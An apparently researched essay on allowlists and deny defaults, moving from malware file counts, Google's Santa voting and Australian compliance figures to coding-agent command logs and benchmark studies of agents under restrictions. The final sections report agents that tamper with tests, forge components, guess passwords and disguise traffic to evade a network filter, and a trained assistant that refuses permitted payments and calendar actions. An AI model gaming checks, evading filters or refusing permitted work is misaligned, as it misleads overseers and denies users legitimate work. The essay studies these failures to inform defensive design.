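In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017) studied billions of program files that appeared on 100 million computers over 12 months and found that 94 percent were present on only one computer.

The study counted each distinct file once, whether it was on one computer or on millions, so its result doesn't mean that 94 percent of the programs people run are unknown. Suppose that 1,000 computers all have the same 300 files, and that each also has 5 files of its own. Of the 5,300 distinct files, 5,000, or 94 percent, are on a single computer. But each computer has only 5 of these among its 305 files, which is less than 2 percent. An allowlist of the 300 shared files would therefore cover nearly everything on each computer, even though it would omit most of the distinct files.

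The few rare files that remain are still hard to judge. Some malware changes its own file for each victim, which makes a denylist of hashes useless against it. But blocking every rare file would also block many harmless ones, such as programs that developers compile on their own machines. Among files seen on only one computer, Li and colleagues found 80 harmless files for every malicious one.

With that ratio, p in the cost model is 1 in 81, or about 1.2 percent. Denying a rare file is better than allowing it if the harm from a malicious file is more than 80 times the value of a harmless one. Malware that steals a company's data could easily do that much harm, so the deny default looks reasonable, but it would refuse about 80 harmless files for each malicious one. The calculation assumes that people want to run the rare files they encounter, but many of these may be minor components that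 nobody chose. The ratio on a company's laptops could also differ from the ratio across 100 million computers.

Security companies cannot classify everything either. *Exploring the Long Tail*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, covers software downloads and has a separate chapter on files that remained unknown. Trend Micro's *A Closer Look at Unpopular Software Downloads and the Risks They Pose* describes a sample of 3 million downloads on hundreds of thousands of machines. The researchers left out popular software and downloads from trusted addresses, and sorted the rest into benign, malicious and unknown. These exclusions suit a study of rare software, but the unknown share of the sample would greatly overstate how often an office worker downloads something that no one can identify.

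Gates and colleagues had 38 participants run CodeShield, a prototype allowlisting program, on their own laptops for six weeks. It blocked new code that the user had not asked for and relied on the user for security decisions. The researchers judged the design usable and promising. Their trial measures how an allowlist affects people more directly than a count of files does, but it was small and would probably miss both rare attacks and programs that people need once a year.

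An organisation most needs to know how many refusals each employee would face in a week. This can't be calculated from file counts, because they don't record how often people start each program. An organisation can calculate it from its own audit logs, but the result applies only to that organisation.

### Google's Macs and the vote

Google's allowlisting software, Santa, has two modes, according to its documentation. In monitor mode, the default, Santa lets every program run unless a rule blocks it. In lockdown mode, it allows only listed programs. In both modes, it records unknown programs so that administrators can examine them later.

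Markowsky and White write that most of Google's computers with Santa ran in lockdown mode, and that maintaining allowlists was "not feasible at scale". Google kept blocking unapproved programs by default but let staff approve them through what it called social voting, which its engineers first presented publicly in 2018.

*Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes a system in which employees voted to allow programs. When an employee tried to start an unknown program, Santa blocked it. A website called Upvote then showed the employee a report from VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and let them vote to allow the program. Once the votes reached a local threshold, the program was allowed only for the people who had voted. Voting continued until it reached a much higher global threshold,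 when every employee could run the program.

Suppose the local threshold is 3 and the global one is 50 (Google let each organisation choose its own numbers). The first two employees who want a drawing program have to wait. When a third votes for it, all three can use it, and a fourth can use it as soon as they vote. After the fiftieth vote, everyone can use it without voting. If the program turns out to be malicious after five votes, it can have run only on those five voters' computers.

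The local threshold therefore makes mistakes less likely and, unlike an ordinary approval, also reduces the harm from a mistake (H in the cost model). Google also made it easier to stop a program than to approve it. A single employee could flag a program as malware, which suspended voting until an administrator reviewed the program.

Additional votes may add less safety than they appear to, because employees who all trust the same clean VirusTotal report are not judging the program independently. Suh and Saltonstall acknowledge that users might approve malware, but argue that the thresholds and the gain in productivity outweigh the risk. They also point out that lockdown mode blocks software that silently installs itself when somebody visits a web page. An employee who gets a warning about a program they never tried to install has good reason to be suspicious. Someone reviewing an AI agent's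 commands usually lacks this clue, because the agent chose them.

Google used broader rules to keep the number of votes down. Administrators could approve a signing certificate, so programs from a trusted company needed no votes. On Macs, where one application can contain many program files, employees could vote on the whole bundle.

Voting cannot help much with a program that only one person uses. If the threshold is 3, a program on one computer will never get enough votes, and Li and colleagues found that most distinct files exist on only one computer. Software developers are the worst affected, because they produce a new program file each time they compile. Google responded by letting administrators trust a compiler, so that whatever it produced could run on the same machine. Santa still offers this feature, and North Pole Security, which now maintains Santa, says that such approvals last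 six months. The rule removes most of the interruptions, but it approves code that no one has reviewed, including any malicious code that the developer compiles by mistake.

Employees for whom this was not enough could ask to leave lockdown mode. If their computer passed a set of checks, Upvote switched it to monitor mode, which allowed unknown programs. Suh and Saltonstall recommend granting this only in exceptional cases. The computers with the most unknown programs were therefore the most likely to allow them by default. Markowsky and White's statement that most computers were in lockdown does not show that the deny default worked for the employees who needed the most unknown programs.

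The published accounts include little information about volume or delay. Suh and Saltonstall do not report how many programs employees requested, how many votes failed or how long people waited for enough colleagues to vote. They report only a technical delay. Santa used to collect new rules at intervals, so an approved program could stay blocked for up to 10 minutes. Google later sent approvals directly, which cut this wait to seconds. Gathering votes may have taken much longer.

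North Pole Security, which sells software for managing Santa, claims that Google ran this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade "without breaking developer workflows". But Google's own staff wrote that people who build new programs may find lockdown mode onerous. The claim is more believable if the approach included the trusted compilers and exemptions, but then it was a mixture of defaults.

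Updates still caused problems long after Google introduced voting. In *Introducing Package Rules* (2026), Markowsky describes a developer who runs `brew upgrade`, a routine command that updates software on a Mac. The update changes the files' hashes, so Santa blocks the new versions until an administrator finds the new hashes and sends out rules for them. Markowsky is advertising a feature that creates these rules automatically for several popular sources of developer software. Administrators can then approve a source instead of each file, much as they do with a trusted installer.

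Another recent feature makes the exemption temporary. North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa 2026.1* explains that a user can switch to monitor mode for a limited time, after which the computer returns to lockdown. A developer can spend an afternoon setting up new tools without leaving the computer on an allow default permanently, but unknown malware can also run during that time.

### What allowlisting stops

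NIST says that properly configured allowlisting "can stop most malware", and ASD calls it one of the most effective ways to protect a system. Both statements come from general guidance that gives no measured catch rate. They are still plausible for malware that arrives as a new program, because even a file that an attacker makes for a single victim will be missing from the allowlist.

An allowlist that stops most malware may still not stop most intrusions. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need to bring any program. Others misuse programs that the allowlist approves, which security specialists call living off the land. Operating systems come with administrative tools and script interpreters that can carry out almost any instructions, so approving one leaves the same gap as an agent's rule that allows `python`.

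Some allowlisting products can check individual scripts, while others can only allow or block a whole scripting language. Blocking a language entirely may be reasonable on a kiosk, but it would probably stop a lot of legitimate work on an administrator's computer.

ASD's main answer is to add a denylist to the allowlist. Microsoft publishes a list of its own programs that attackers can misuse in this way, and ASD recommends blocking them even though most allowlists would approve them. As with Ranum's permissive firewalls, someone must learn about each danger before adding it to the list. The task is smaller here because it covers only approved programs rather than all malware. However, an organisation may need some of the programs on the list. ASD also advises keeping antivirus software, so it does not treat an allowlist as sufficient protection.

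NIST says organisations need dedicated staff to manage allowlisting, as they do for antivirus or intrusion detection software. It suggests that a product requiring more maintenance may still be cheaper overall if it prevents more incidents. That depends on how often incidents would otherwise occur, which varies between organisations. The argument is strongest for a server that runs the same few programs all year and weakest for a developer's laptop, where the list changes daily and the exceptions are so broad that the remaining rules may not stop much.

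### How many government bodies keep it up

Australia publishes unusually detailed figures on adoption because its government has made application control one of the Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures. Organisations rate themselves on each measure from Level 0 to Level 3. Since July 2022, departments and some other government bodies have had to reach at least Level 2 on all eight. Government companies and corporate bodies are encouraged but not required to take part in the survey that tracks progress.

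ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports the results of this survey. In the latest round, 180 federal government bodies responded, 94 percent of the total.

| Financial year | Level 2 or higher on application control | Level 2 or higher on all eight measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57 percent | 25 percent |
| 2023–24 | 36 percent | 15 percent |
| 2024–25 | 48 percent | 22 percent |

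In November 2023, ASD made Level 2 harder to reach by requiring a yearly review of the rules and by moving Microsoft's list of programs that attackers can misuse, which bodies must block, from Level 3 to Level 2. ASD attributes the large fall in the middle year to these changes, so the fall does not mean that a fifth of these bodies abandoned their allowlists. Many of the bodies that had previously passed apparently had an allowlist but did not review it every year or did not block the programs on Microsoft's list. Some of them had caught up by 2024–25.

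By this measure, two of the Essential Eight were harder than application control in 2024–25. Restricting administrators' privileges was slightly harder, at 46 percent, and multi-factor authentication was much harder, at 34 percent. Restricting macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, was the easiest, at 81 percent. Of the bodies, 59 percent said that old technology had hindered their progress on the Essential Eight as a whole.

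These ratings are generous in some respects, because the bodies report their own results and can count a different protection if it is equally strong. Level 2 also leaves some gaps. For example, ASD's *Application control* requires control over drivers, the software that operates hardware, on internet-facing servers only at Level 3. The survey does not measure how many harmless programs the rules refuse or how many attacks they stop, so a body could reach Level 2 with rules that interrupt its staff every day or with path rules so broad that they leave hardly any program unclassified.

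The series may soon end, leaving no later figures to compare with the 48 percent. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia replaces Essential Eight with new Essentials* that ASD announced new guidance in July 2026, after growing concern that the Essential Eight no longer fitted how organisations use technology, including cloud services. iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports that organisations will describe their security area by area instead of moving up through maturity levels.

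## Records of coding agents: how often a command is on no list

An organisation can run an allowlist in audit mode to see what it would block. A similar test is possible with a coding agent's trajectory, the full record of its actions on one task, including its shell commands. Anyone with a set of trajectories can count how many commands a given list would cover. Several research groups have published command counts, but they were studying how agents work or how to train them, not permissions.

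### Counts from practice tasks

The most detailed counts come from tasks that researchers created to produce training data. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks from published instruction packages for agents. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model invent tasks in ten fields. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) adapted its tasks from questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. All or most of the agents used Terminus-2, software that gives a model only a terminal, so they used shell commands even to read and edit files.

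| Study | Model that produced the trajectories | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39,136 commands in 1,270 successful trajectories |
| Peng and colleagues | MiniMax M2 and M2.1 | Over 720 distinct commands in 11,255 trajectories |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 153,496 commands that change something or run a program, and 138,488 that only look, in 15,389 trajectories |

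The agents that Shi and colleagues studied mostly used a few commands. `cat`, which prints or writes a file, made up 46.4 percent of all uses. `cat`, `python3`, which runs Python programs, and `ls`, which lists a folder, together made up 69.5 percent. The ten most common commands made up 88.4 percent.

The 720 distinct commands in the second collection don't necessarily contradict this, because a few can account for most uses while hundreds of others appear occasionally, as with the program files in the previous section. The count is also low, because Peng and colleagues took only the first command of each entry and kept only names in a public index of Linux commands, which leaves out scripts the agent had just written. But they spread the tasks fairly evenly over fields such as networking and system administration, so specialist tools probably appear more often than in most developers' work.

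If an owner put all 720 names on an allowlist, the list would include `su`, which switches to another user's account, and `ufw`, which changes the computer's firewall.

### From one command to a whole task

Suppose that an owner allows the ten commonest commands in Shi and colleagues' collection and nothing else. The list covers 34,598 of the 39,136 uses and leaves 4,538, or 11.6 percent, to the default. The average trajectory has about 31 commands. If each had an independent 11.6 percent chance of being unlisted, the chance that a trajectory contains at least one would be:

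1 − (1 − 0.116)³¹ ≈ 0.98

A deny default would therefore interrupt about 98 percent of tasks, although the list covers almost nine uses in ten.

The true figure is lower because unlisted commands cluster in some tasks. An agent that repairs a database may call the database program ten times, while an agent that edits a report never needs it. The 4,538 unlisted uses average about 3.6 per trajectory. Dividing 3.6 by the average number of unlisted uses in an affected trajectory gives the share of trajectories affected. The published totals are compatible with an average of 6, which would mean the default interrupts 60 percent of tasks, or 12, which would mean it interrupts 30 percent.

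Differences in length also lower the share of trajectories that contain an unlisted command. If half of the trajectories had 10 commands and the other half had 52, the average would still be 31, but only about 85 percent would contain an unlisted command, even without clustering. Short trajectories often contain none, and long ones cannot make up for this because almost all of them already contain at least one.

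For other reasons, 11.6 percent looks too low. The ten commands were chosen from the same trajectories used to score them, so the list would probably cover less of any new work. The count also includes only successful runs, which were 21 percent of those that finished. Failing agents may try more unusual commands, though they may also just repeat the usual ones.

The share also depends on whether commands or turns are counted. These agents issued about 2.6 commands per turn. If the permission software held a whole turn whenever at least one of its commands was unlisted, it would hold about 27 percent of turns, again assuming independence. An owner who reads "11.6 percent" as the share of requests that need approval could expect less than half the true number.

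### The example rules applied to 153,496 commands

Yang and colleagues published counts for individual commands, so one can apply an actual rule set to them. The rule set below is Fan and colleagues' example from the first section, which requires approval for any command on neither list.

Some of these rules apply only to certain uses of a program. They allow `git status` and deny `git push`, but `git commit` is on neither list. They deny `rm` (which deletes files) only with the option `-rf`, and `chmod` (which changes permissions) only with `-R`. The published counts give program names without options, so the calculation needs assumptions.

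| Command | Uses | Assumption | Uses that no rule names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat`, writing a file | 44,878 | The rule that allows `cat` covers them all | 0 |
| `python3`, `python`, `node`, `bash` | 38,402 | None needed: no rule names these | 38,402 |
| `mkdir`, `sed`, `cp`, and `echo` writing a file | 24,605 | None needed: no rule names these | 24,605 |
| `git` | 17,796 | Half match a rule | 8,898 |
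| `chmod` | 10,784 | None use `-R` | 10,784 |
| `rm` | 4,550 | Half use `-rf` | 2,275 |
| All other commands | 12,481 | None are on either list | 12,481 |
| Total | 153,496 | | 97,445 (63 percent) |

The result depends heavily on these guesses. The unclassified share would be 41 percent if every use of `git`, `chmod`, `rm` and the other commands matched a rule, and 71 percent if none did. The assumption about `cat` matters just as much, because the central estimate rises from 63 to 93 percent if the software detects that `cat` is writing a file and prompts for approval.

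The rules cover more of the read-only commands, because they allow `ls`, `head`, `tail`, `wc` and `cat`, but they still leave about 26 percent of read-only commands to the default. Across both kinds of command, about 45 percent (132,803 of 291,984) are unclassified. The average trajectory has 19 commands, so it would produce about nine requests for approval.

Better rules would remove some of these requests at little risk. Fan and colleagues allow `rg`, a search program, but not `grep`, an older program for the same job. Adding `grep`, `which` and `diff`, all of which only read, would cover another 5 percent of commands. The interpreters in the second row of the table make up 13 percent of all commands, but allowing them would make the rules far too broad.

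The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules because, in their standard set-up, Fan and colleagues gave their agent separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, so less of that work would have reached the shell rules. The choice of tasks also affects the counts. `git` accounts for 12 percent of the state-changing commands partly because Yang and colleagues included it among the 98 topics they drew questions from.

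### Harmless and destructive uses of the same name

A command can be on a list even though nobody anticipated what the agent would do with it. The clearest case is `cat`, which can display a file (`cat notes.txt`) or replace its contents (`cat > notes.txt`). Of the 88,208 uses of `cat` in Yang and colleagues' collection, 49.1 percent read a file and 50.9 percent wrote one.

Fan and colleagues allow `cat` as a read-only command. Their separate tool for writing files refuses to overwrite a file unless the agent has read all of it in the same session, and it shows the user the proposed change first. If the rule for `cat` matches only the command's name, an agent can use `cat` in the shell to make the same change and avoid both checks. It may do this without intending to evade them, since writing files with `cat` was the most common state-changing action in the Stack Overflow tasks.

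A rule that allows `python3` has the same weakness. If a list allows the ten most common commands in Shi and colleagues' collection, an agent can write a script with `cat` and run it with `python3`, whatever the script does. But removing `python3` from that list would leave more uses unlisted. `python3` and `ls` together account for 23 percent of uses, so if `python3` is the more common of the two, removing it would raise the unlisted share from 11.6 to at least 23 percent.

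The share of commands on no list does not measure the share of unanticipated actions, because many unlisted commands do something ordinary, such as create a folder, and some listed commands are used in unanticipated ways. Someone would have to judge each command by its effect to find out whether the share of unlisted commands is too high or too low as an estimate.

Two teams sorted commands by effect and got very different results. Shi and colleagues classified 84.7 percent of commands as observation, while the counts from Yang and colleagues imply 47 percent. Both teams studied DeepSeek models in the same terminal software, and both considered how the agent used `cat` as well as the command's name. Differences in tasks and model versions may explain part of the gap, but differences in sorting probably do too. A rule such as "allow anything that only reads" would face the same difficulty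 in sorting commands.

Software may also fail to recognise a command. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their parser cannot fully recover commands that the shell assembles while running. In the Stack Overflow collection, 23 percent of the agent's turns contained no command that the parser recognised. Some of these turns may have involved no command. In others, the agent may have been typing into a text editor or a second shell, which is possible because Terminus-2 passes keystrokes straight to a terminal. A permission checker that reads only the text of commands would miss the same activity, but a sandbox would not, because it does not rely on reading commands.

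### Developers' own sessions

Daily work is less tidy than practice tasks, which have complete instructions, automatic tests and no interruptions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes that GitHub's Copilot agent proposed after a developer assigned it a problem. In 42 percent of cases, the developer sent the agent back for more work, typically twice. One job can therefore include several trajectories, each of which may call for an unlisted command. Later trajectories tend to be shorter because the requests are usually small.

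*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger record of the same service, covering 635,886 sessions in 40,565 public projects. Developers did not have to opt in. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls. About 17 of these (37.4 percent) involved the shell, though some only fetched the output of an earlier command. The paper groups calls by type of tool and does not rank individual commands, but the dataset includes the text of every command, so others could apply a rule set to all of them.

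Other large collections are less useful for this purpose. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only aggregate figures, and the TraceLab project removed tool inputs from its logs before releasing them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions that include command executions, but its subject is misalignment between developers and their agents.

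*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a frequency table for daily work. It sorts 1,996,558 tool calls from almost 18,000 sessions, about 69 percent of them with Claude Code. Of these calls, 916,444 were shell commands, with text searches counted separately.

| Group of shell commands | Calls | Programs in the group include | On the example lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
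| Miscellaneous | 313,837 | `sed`, `sleep`, `for`, `docker`, `gcloud` | None of these |
| Files and folders | 245,291 | `cd`, `ls`, `cat`, `rm`, `mkdir` | Some |
| Version control | 208,746 | `git`, `gh` | Some |
| Building and running code | 117,014 | `go`, `python`, `cargo`, `npm` | None of these |
| Network | 31,556 | `ssh`, `curl`, `wget` | None of these |

The miscellaneous, building and network groups contain 462,407 calls. None of the programs that Baumann and colleagues name in these groups is on either of Fan and colleagues' lists. If the rarer programs in these groups are also unlisted, the example rules would leave at least 50 percent of shell commands to the default, before counting unlisted commands in the other two groups, such as `mkdir` and `git commit`. Those calls make up 23 percent of all tool calls and average about 26 per session. The number varies widely, because some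 sessions consist of one question and others go on for hours.

The miscellaneous group is the largest, with 34 percent of shell commands. In the practice tasks, by contrast, ten commands covered 88 percent of uses. Daily work involves more varied tools, including cloud services and a team's own programs. The researchers also seem to have sorted calls by their first word, since the names include `for`. `for` starts a loop that can contain any other command, so a rule based on the first word would not check what the loop does.

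These sessions are not typical of how all developers use agents. They come from people who installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16 percent come from the project that develops Entire itself. Sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent produced usually went unrecorded, and none of the sessions include private company code.

Combining more than 700 projects in one table may also make the problem look worse than it is for any one person. An allowlist for all of them would need many more names than a list for one. A short list could work well for a developer who uses the same twenty programs every day. Measuring this would require a separate count for each project, using early sessions to write the list and later ones to test it.

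### Lists from old sessions and new work

A list's held-out coverage is the share of commands it covers in trajectories that were not used to make it. This is the figure an owner needs, because the list has to work on future tasks. None of the studies above reports it. The 88.4 percent for ten commands is coverage of the same trajectories that were used to rank the commands.

Statisticians can estimate part of the answer from a single log. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next command has a new name is roughly the number of names that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of uses. In an invented example, a log of 10,000 commands contains 150 names that appear once, so about 1.5 percent of the next commands will have new names. The estimate assumes that future work resembles past work, so it will be too low when a team starts a project in another programming language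 and many new commands arrive together.

A direct test would build a list from some projects and apply it to others. *Ajar* (2026), which evaluates defences for tool-using assistants, uses this kind of design. One program it tests predicts whether a user would permit an action, partly from that user's earlier decisions. *Ajar* splits the tasks into five groups and judges each task using a history built only from the other groups. The benchmark has no real users, so this history consists of the correct answers for those other tasks, without the mistakes real people would have made.

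Another approach is to train the agent itself to stay within limits. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), an agent trained this way behaved safely in all 1,020 attempts at kinds of task absent from its training, compared with 689 for the untrained version with the same instructions. The perfect score may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers trained three versions and ran the full evaluation on the most stable one. That version had succeeded safely on 98 percent of routine tasks, compared with 86 percent for each of the others. Even an agent with a perfect score could take many actions that a fixed list of commands would leave unclassified, because the score measures whether the agent avoids using more authority than it needs.

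*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) shows more directly that an assistant can in effect learn to refuse a permitted action when its training records contain no legitimate example of it. The researchers trained an assistant to follow a policy, using 3,345 recorded attempts at office, banking and travel tasks, and then gave it new tasks. The records contained 81 legitimate uses of a tool for creating files, and the assistant kept using that tool about as often as before. No safe attempt in the records included a legitimate use of the tool for sending money, and on new banking tasks, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts.

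Although the records included 25 proper uses of the tool for creating calendar events, the trained assistant stopped using it on new travel tasks, including the two that required it. The researchers then trained again with fewer examples of refused calls, at most two for each legitimate use of a tool. This helped with office tasks, but the assistant still completed no travel task that required it to change anything.

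## Twelve coding agents under a deny default

An allowlist that covers an agent's past work may fit its next job badly. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) enforced a network allowlist written for developers in general on tasks that its writers had not considered. They counted how often it blocked agents and measured the resulting task failures and extra spending. Their test, Boundary-Bench, also restricts file changes and administrator privileges.

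The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs done in a terminal, such as compiling a program, repairing a Git repository or training a small model. Terminal-Bench (2026) released this version in May after fixing 28 of the tasks. An automatic check tests whether the agent has succeeded.

Davidovich and colleagues paired twelve models with agent software. Claude models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four others in Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three restriction levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

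At the control level, the agent works as root, the account that can change anything on the machine, and has an open network connection. At the middle level, it works as an ordinary user, with the network and file restrictions still off. The strictest level restricts three things together:

| Restriction | What the agent can do | What it gets if it tries anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Reach 205 listed domains and its own model provider | A bare "403" response or a refused connection |
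| Files | Read files anywhere, but write only to working, temporary and cache folders | A "read-only file system" error |
| Privileges | Work as an ordinary user with no way to become root | An "operation not permitted" error |

The network and file restrictions are both deny defaults with an allowlist of exceptions. The limits on privileges are closer to an explicit prohibition. The operating system applies all three to every program the agent starts. Nobody tells the agent about the policy, so it sees only errors that a badly configured computer could also produce.

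### The 21 domains that the list left out

The researchers adapted their 205 domains from the default list that Anthropic uses for cloud sessions of Claude Code. The list includes GitHub, the main package registries and several cloud providers. To see what it missed, they went through the reference solution for each task. Of the 89 solutions, 36 need the network. Together, those 36 use 30 distinct domains, nine of which are on the list.

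The rules therefore left 70 percent of distinct domains to the default. The missing domains included CRAN (the main source of packages for the statistics language R), Debian's software mirrors, and Hugging Face (where people publish models and datasets). Another general list would have had different gaps. For example, the preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes debian.org. A real organisation would also add domains as its staff found them missing. Davidovich and colleagues added none, because doing so would have fitted the list to the test.

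Yet the network restriction alone made only one task impossible. That task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and the necessary file is available only through Hugging Face's own servers. For the other tasks, a permitted site had an equivalent, or the solution did not need the download. The researchers proved this by writing new solutions that obey the policy:

| What the task needs | Blocked source | Permitted substitute |
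|---|---|---|
| An R package for Bayesian networks | CRAN | The same version, copied on GitHub |
| The weights of a language model | Hugging Face | Identical files in Hugging Face's older storage at Amazon |
| Protein structures | A protein database | An archive of the database at Amazon |
| Software that reads text in images | Debian | The conda-forge package collection |

Two of the original solutions failed only because they tried to install tools that the task did not require.

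Agents found some of these routes themselves. One task needs RStan, an R package for statistical modelling. In 31 of 36 runs, agents could not reach CRAN's main mirrors and tried others until they found that a permitted operating-system repository carried the package.

Such substitutes exist partly because some of the list's entries are very broad. One allows every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can rent storage. The list also allows GitHub, where anyone can open an account. An agent following a malicious instruction could use the same sites to send data out. A firewall that leaves web ports open has the same weakness, because any new application can use them.

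### Refusals in a third of runs

At the strictest level, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records (33 percent) had at least one refusal. The researchers left out another 36 percent of runs because the stored logs were cut short, which excluded far more of Grok 4.5's runs than of the others'.

The 2,051 runs produced 5,800 refusals, or 2.8 per run. The example rules in the previous section would have sent about nine commands per task to the default. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but we should expect a gap because a sandbox lets `mkdir`, `pytest` and `python3` run as long as they stay inside the boundary.

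| Type of refusal | Runs with at least one | Total refusals | Average per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Network refusals dominate the total because of repetition. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of them came from repeat attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already refused in the same run. Package installers made some of these attempts automatically, without the agent deciding to retry. The number of refusals therefore greatly overstates how many different things the agents needed.

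Five of the 88 tasks with usable records accounted for 53 percent of all refusals. Fourteen tasks had none, and another 34 had at most five across all their runs. Two of the top five tasks, which together had 19 percent of all refusals, need files that Hugging Face publishes, so one extra rule allowing that site might have prevented many refusals. An owner who reads the log could probably prevent most refusals by looking at a handful of tasks.

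### Lost tasks and higher bills

Seven of the 89 tasks cannot be done under the strictest policy. One is the dataset task, and the other six require installing or configuring something in a folder that the policy makes read-only. On the remaining 82, the success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent.

| Outcome on the 82 tasks (percent of runs) | Control | Ordinary user | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
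| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Most of the loss appears at the middle level. Removing root access caused a loss of 5.6 points, and adding the network allowlist, read-only folders and tighter privilege limits caused a further loss of only 1.8. The allowlist could cause a larger loss on its own, because several restrictions can break the same task. If an agent already fails a task because it cannot install a package without root, blocking the download as well does not add to the loss.

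Over all 89 tasks, every pairing succeeded less often and cost more, but the size of these changes varied widely. The costs below are for running all the tasks once.

| Model and software | Success, control | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $123 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | $46 | $59 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | $215 | $290 |
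| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | $114 | $138 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, and its cost rose the most, by 167.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points. These drops are slightly overstated because the original checks rejected some valid work. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in their own folder, which the original check did not cover. That check passed none of the 36 runs at the strictest level, while a corrected one passed 80.6 percent of them.

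The seven impossible tasks account for some 60 percent of the 167.3 percent rise in Grok 4.5's costs. It spent about $1.30 on them at the control level and about $48 at the strictest level. On the 82 possible tasks, its costs rose by 68 percent and its success fell by only 2.4 points. The extra spending may not explain why the fall was so small, because GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 3.2 points on the same tasks while its costs rose by 24 percent.

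### What agents do after an unexplained refusal

Agents seldom gave up quickly. To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times at the control level and 100 times at the strictest level on each of two tasks, and read all 200 of the restricted runs. One task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, and the other was to train an image classifier with an old program called Caffe. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The extra cost almost always (97 percent) came from a workaround, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source or found substitute data. Success stayed at about 84 percent for CompCert but fell from 90 to 29 percent for Caffe.

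A workaround can also produce correct results and still fail the task. In the RStan task, the statistical results were correct in all but two runs, yet no run passed. Each agent had installed the package in a private folder and set the path only in its own script, so a new R session could not load it. A person who asked for RStan on a shared machine would have had the same problem.

The researchers counted a failed run as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth for its task. An agent that worked for half the allotted time and then reported the obstacle would count as having produced a wrong solution, so the count of early stops does not measure how often agents admitted they could not complete a task.

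Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this behaviour more directly in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable software repairs and broke the environment in controlled ways, for example by making the source code read-only. For each kind of fault, they defined how much an agent must have seen to know that it needs outside help. With a read-only folder, it must have seen both a failed edit and then a refused attempt to change the permissions. They gave eight models 80 steps each.

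When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6 percent of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34 percent of runs used all 80 steps. The agents could have ended the run at any time by submitting their work as unverified.

In 3.9 percent of runs, an agent guessed passwords, tried to read protected credentials or tampered with the tests after it had enough evidence to stop. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18 percent of its runs. Chen and colleagues found no such attempts before an agent had that evidence. The first section's formula for denying leaves out the harm from these attempts.

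Refusals can also lead to faked results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) gave agents 642 programming tasks and blocked all network traffic except to the model itself. Some agents that could not download a software component forged one. The forgeries passed the tests in the agent's own sandbox but failed when the researchers graded the work in a clean copy. In another run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to its model provider, and the network filter blocked that too. In Boundary-Bench's impossible dataset task, 13 runs passed by submitting the exact number the check expected. The researchers could not tell where the models got it, though memory of the published benchmark is one possible explanation.

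Persisting after a refusal is still hard to condemn in general. There was no legitimate way around the read-only folder in Chen and colleagues' study, but there was one in 82 of Boundary-Bench's 89 tasks, and both kinds of block look like an ordinary system error at first. An agent that stopped at every refusal would have wasted less money but completed fewer tasks.

Giving the agent a way to ask for help reduces the waste. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions for using it, the share of runs that used up their steps fell from 34 to 6.7 percent. Unsafe attempts after sufficient evidence fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. The tool had a small drawback, since in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would soon have cleared. It also did little for models that rarely used it, such as Qwen3-Coder 30B, which used it in only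 a fifth of the runs that needed help.

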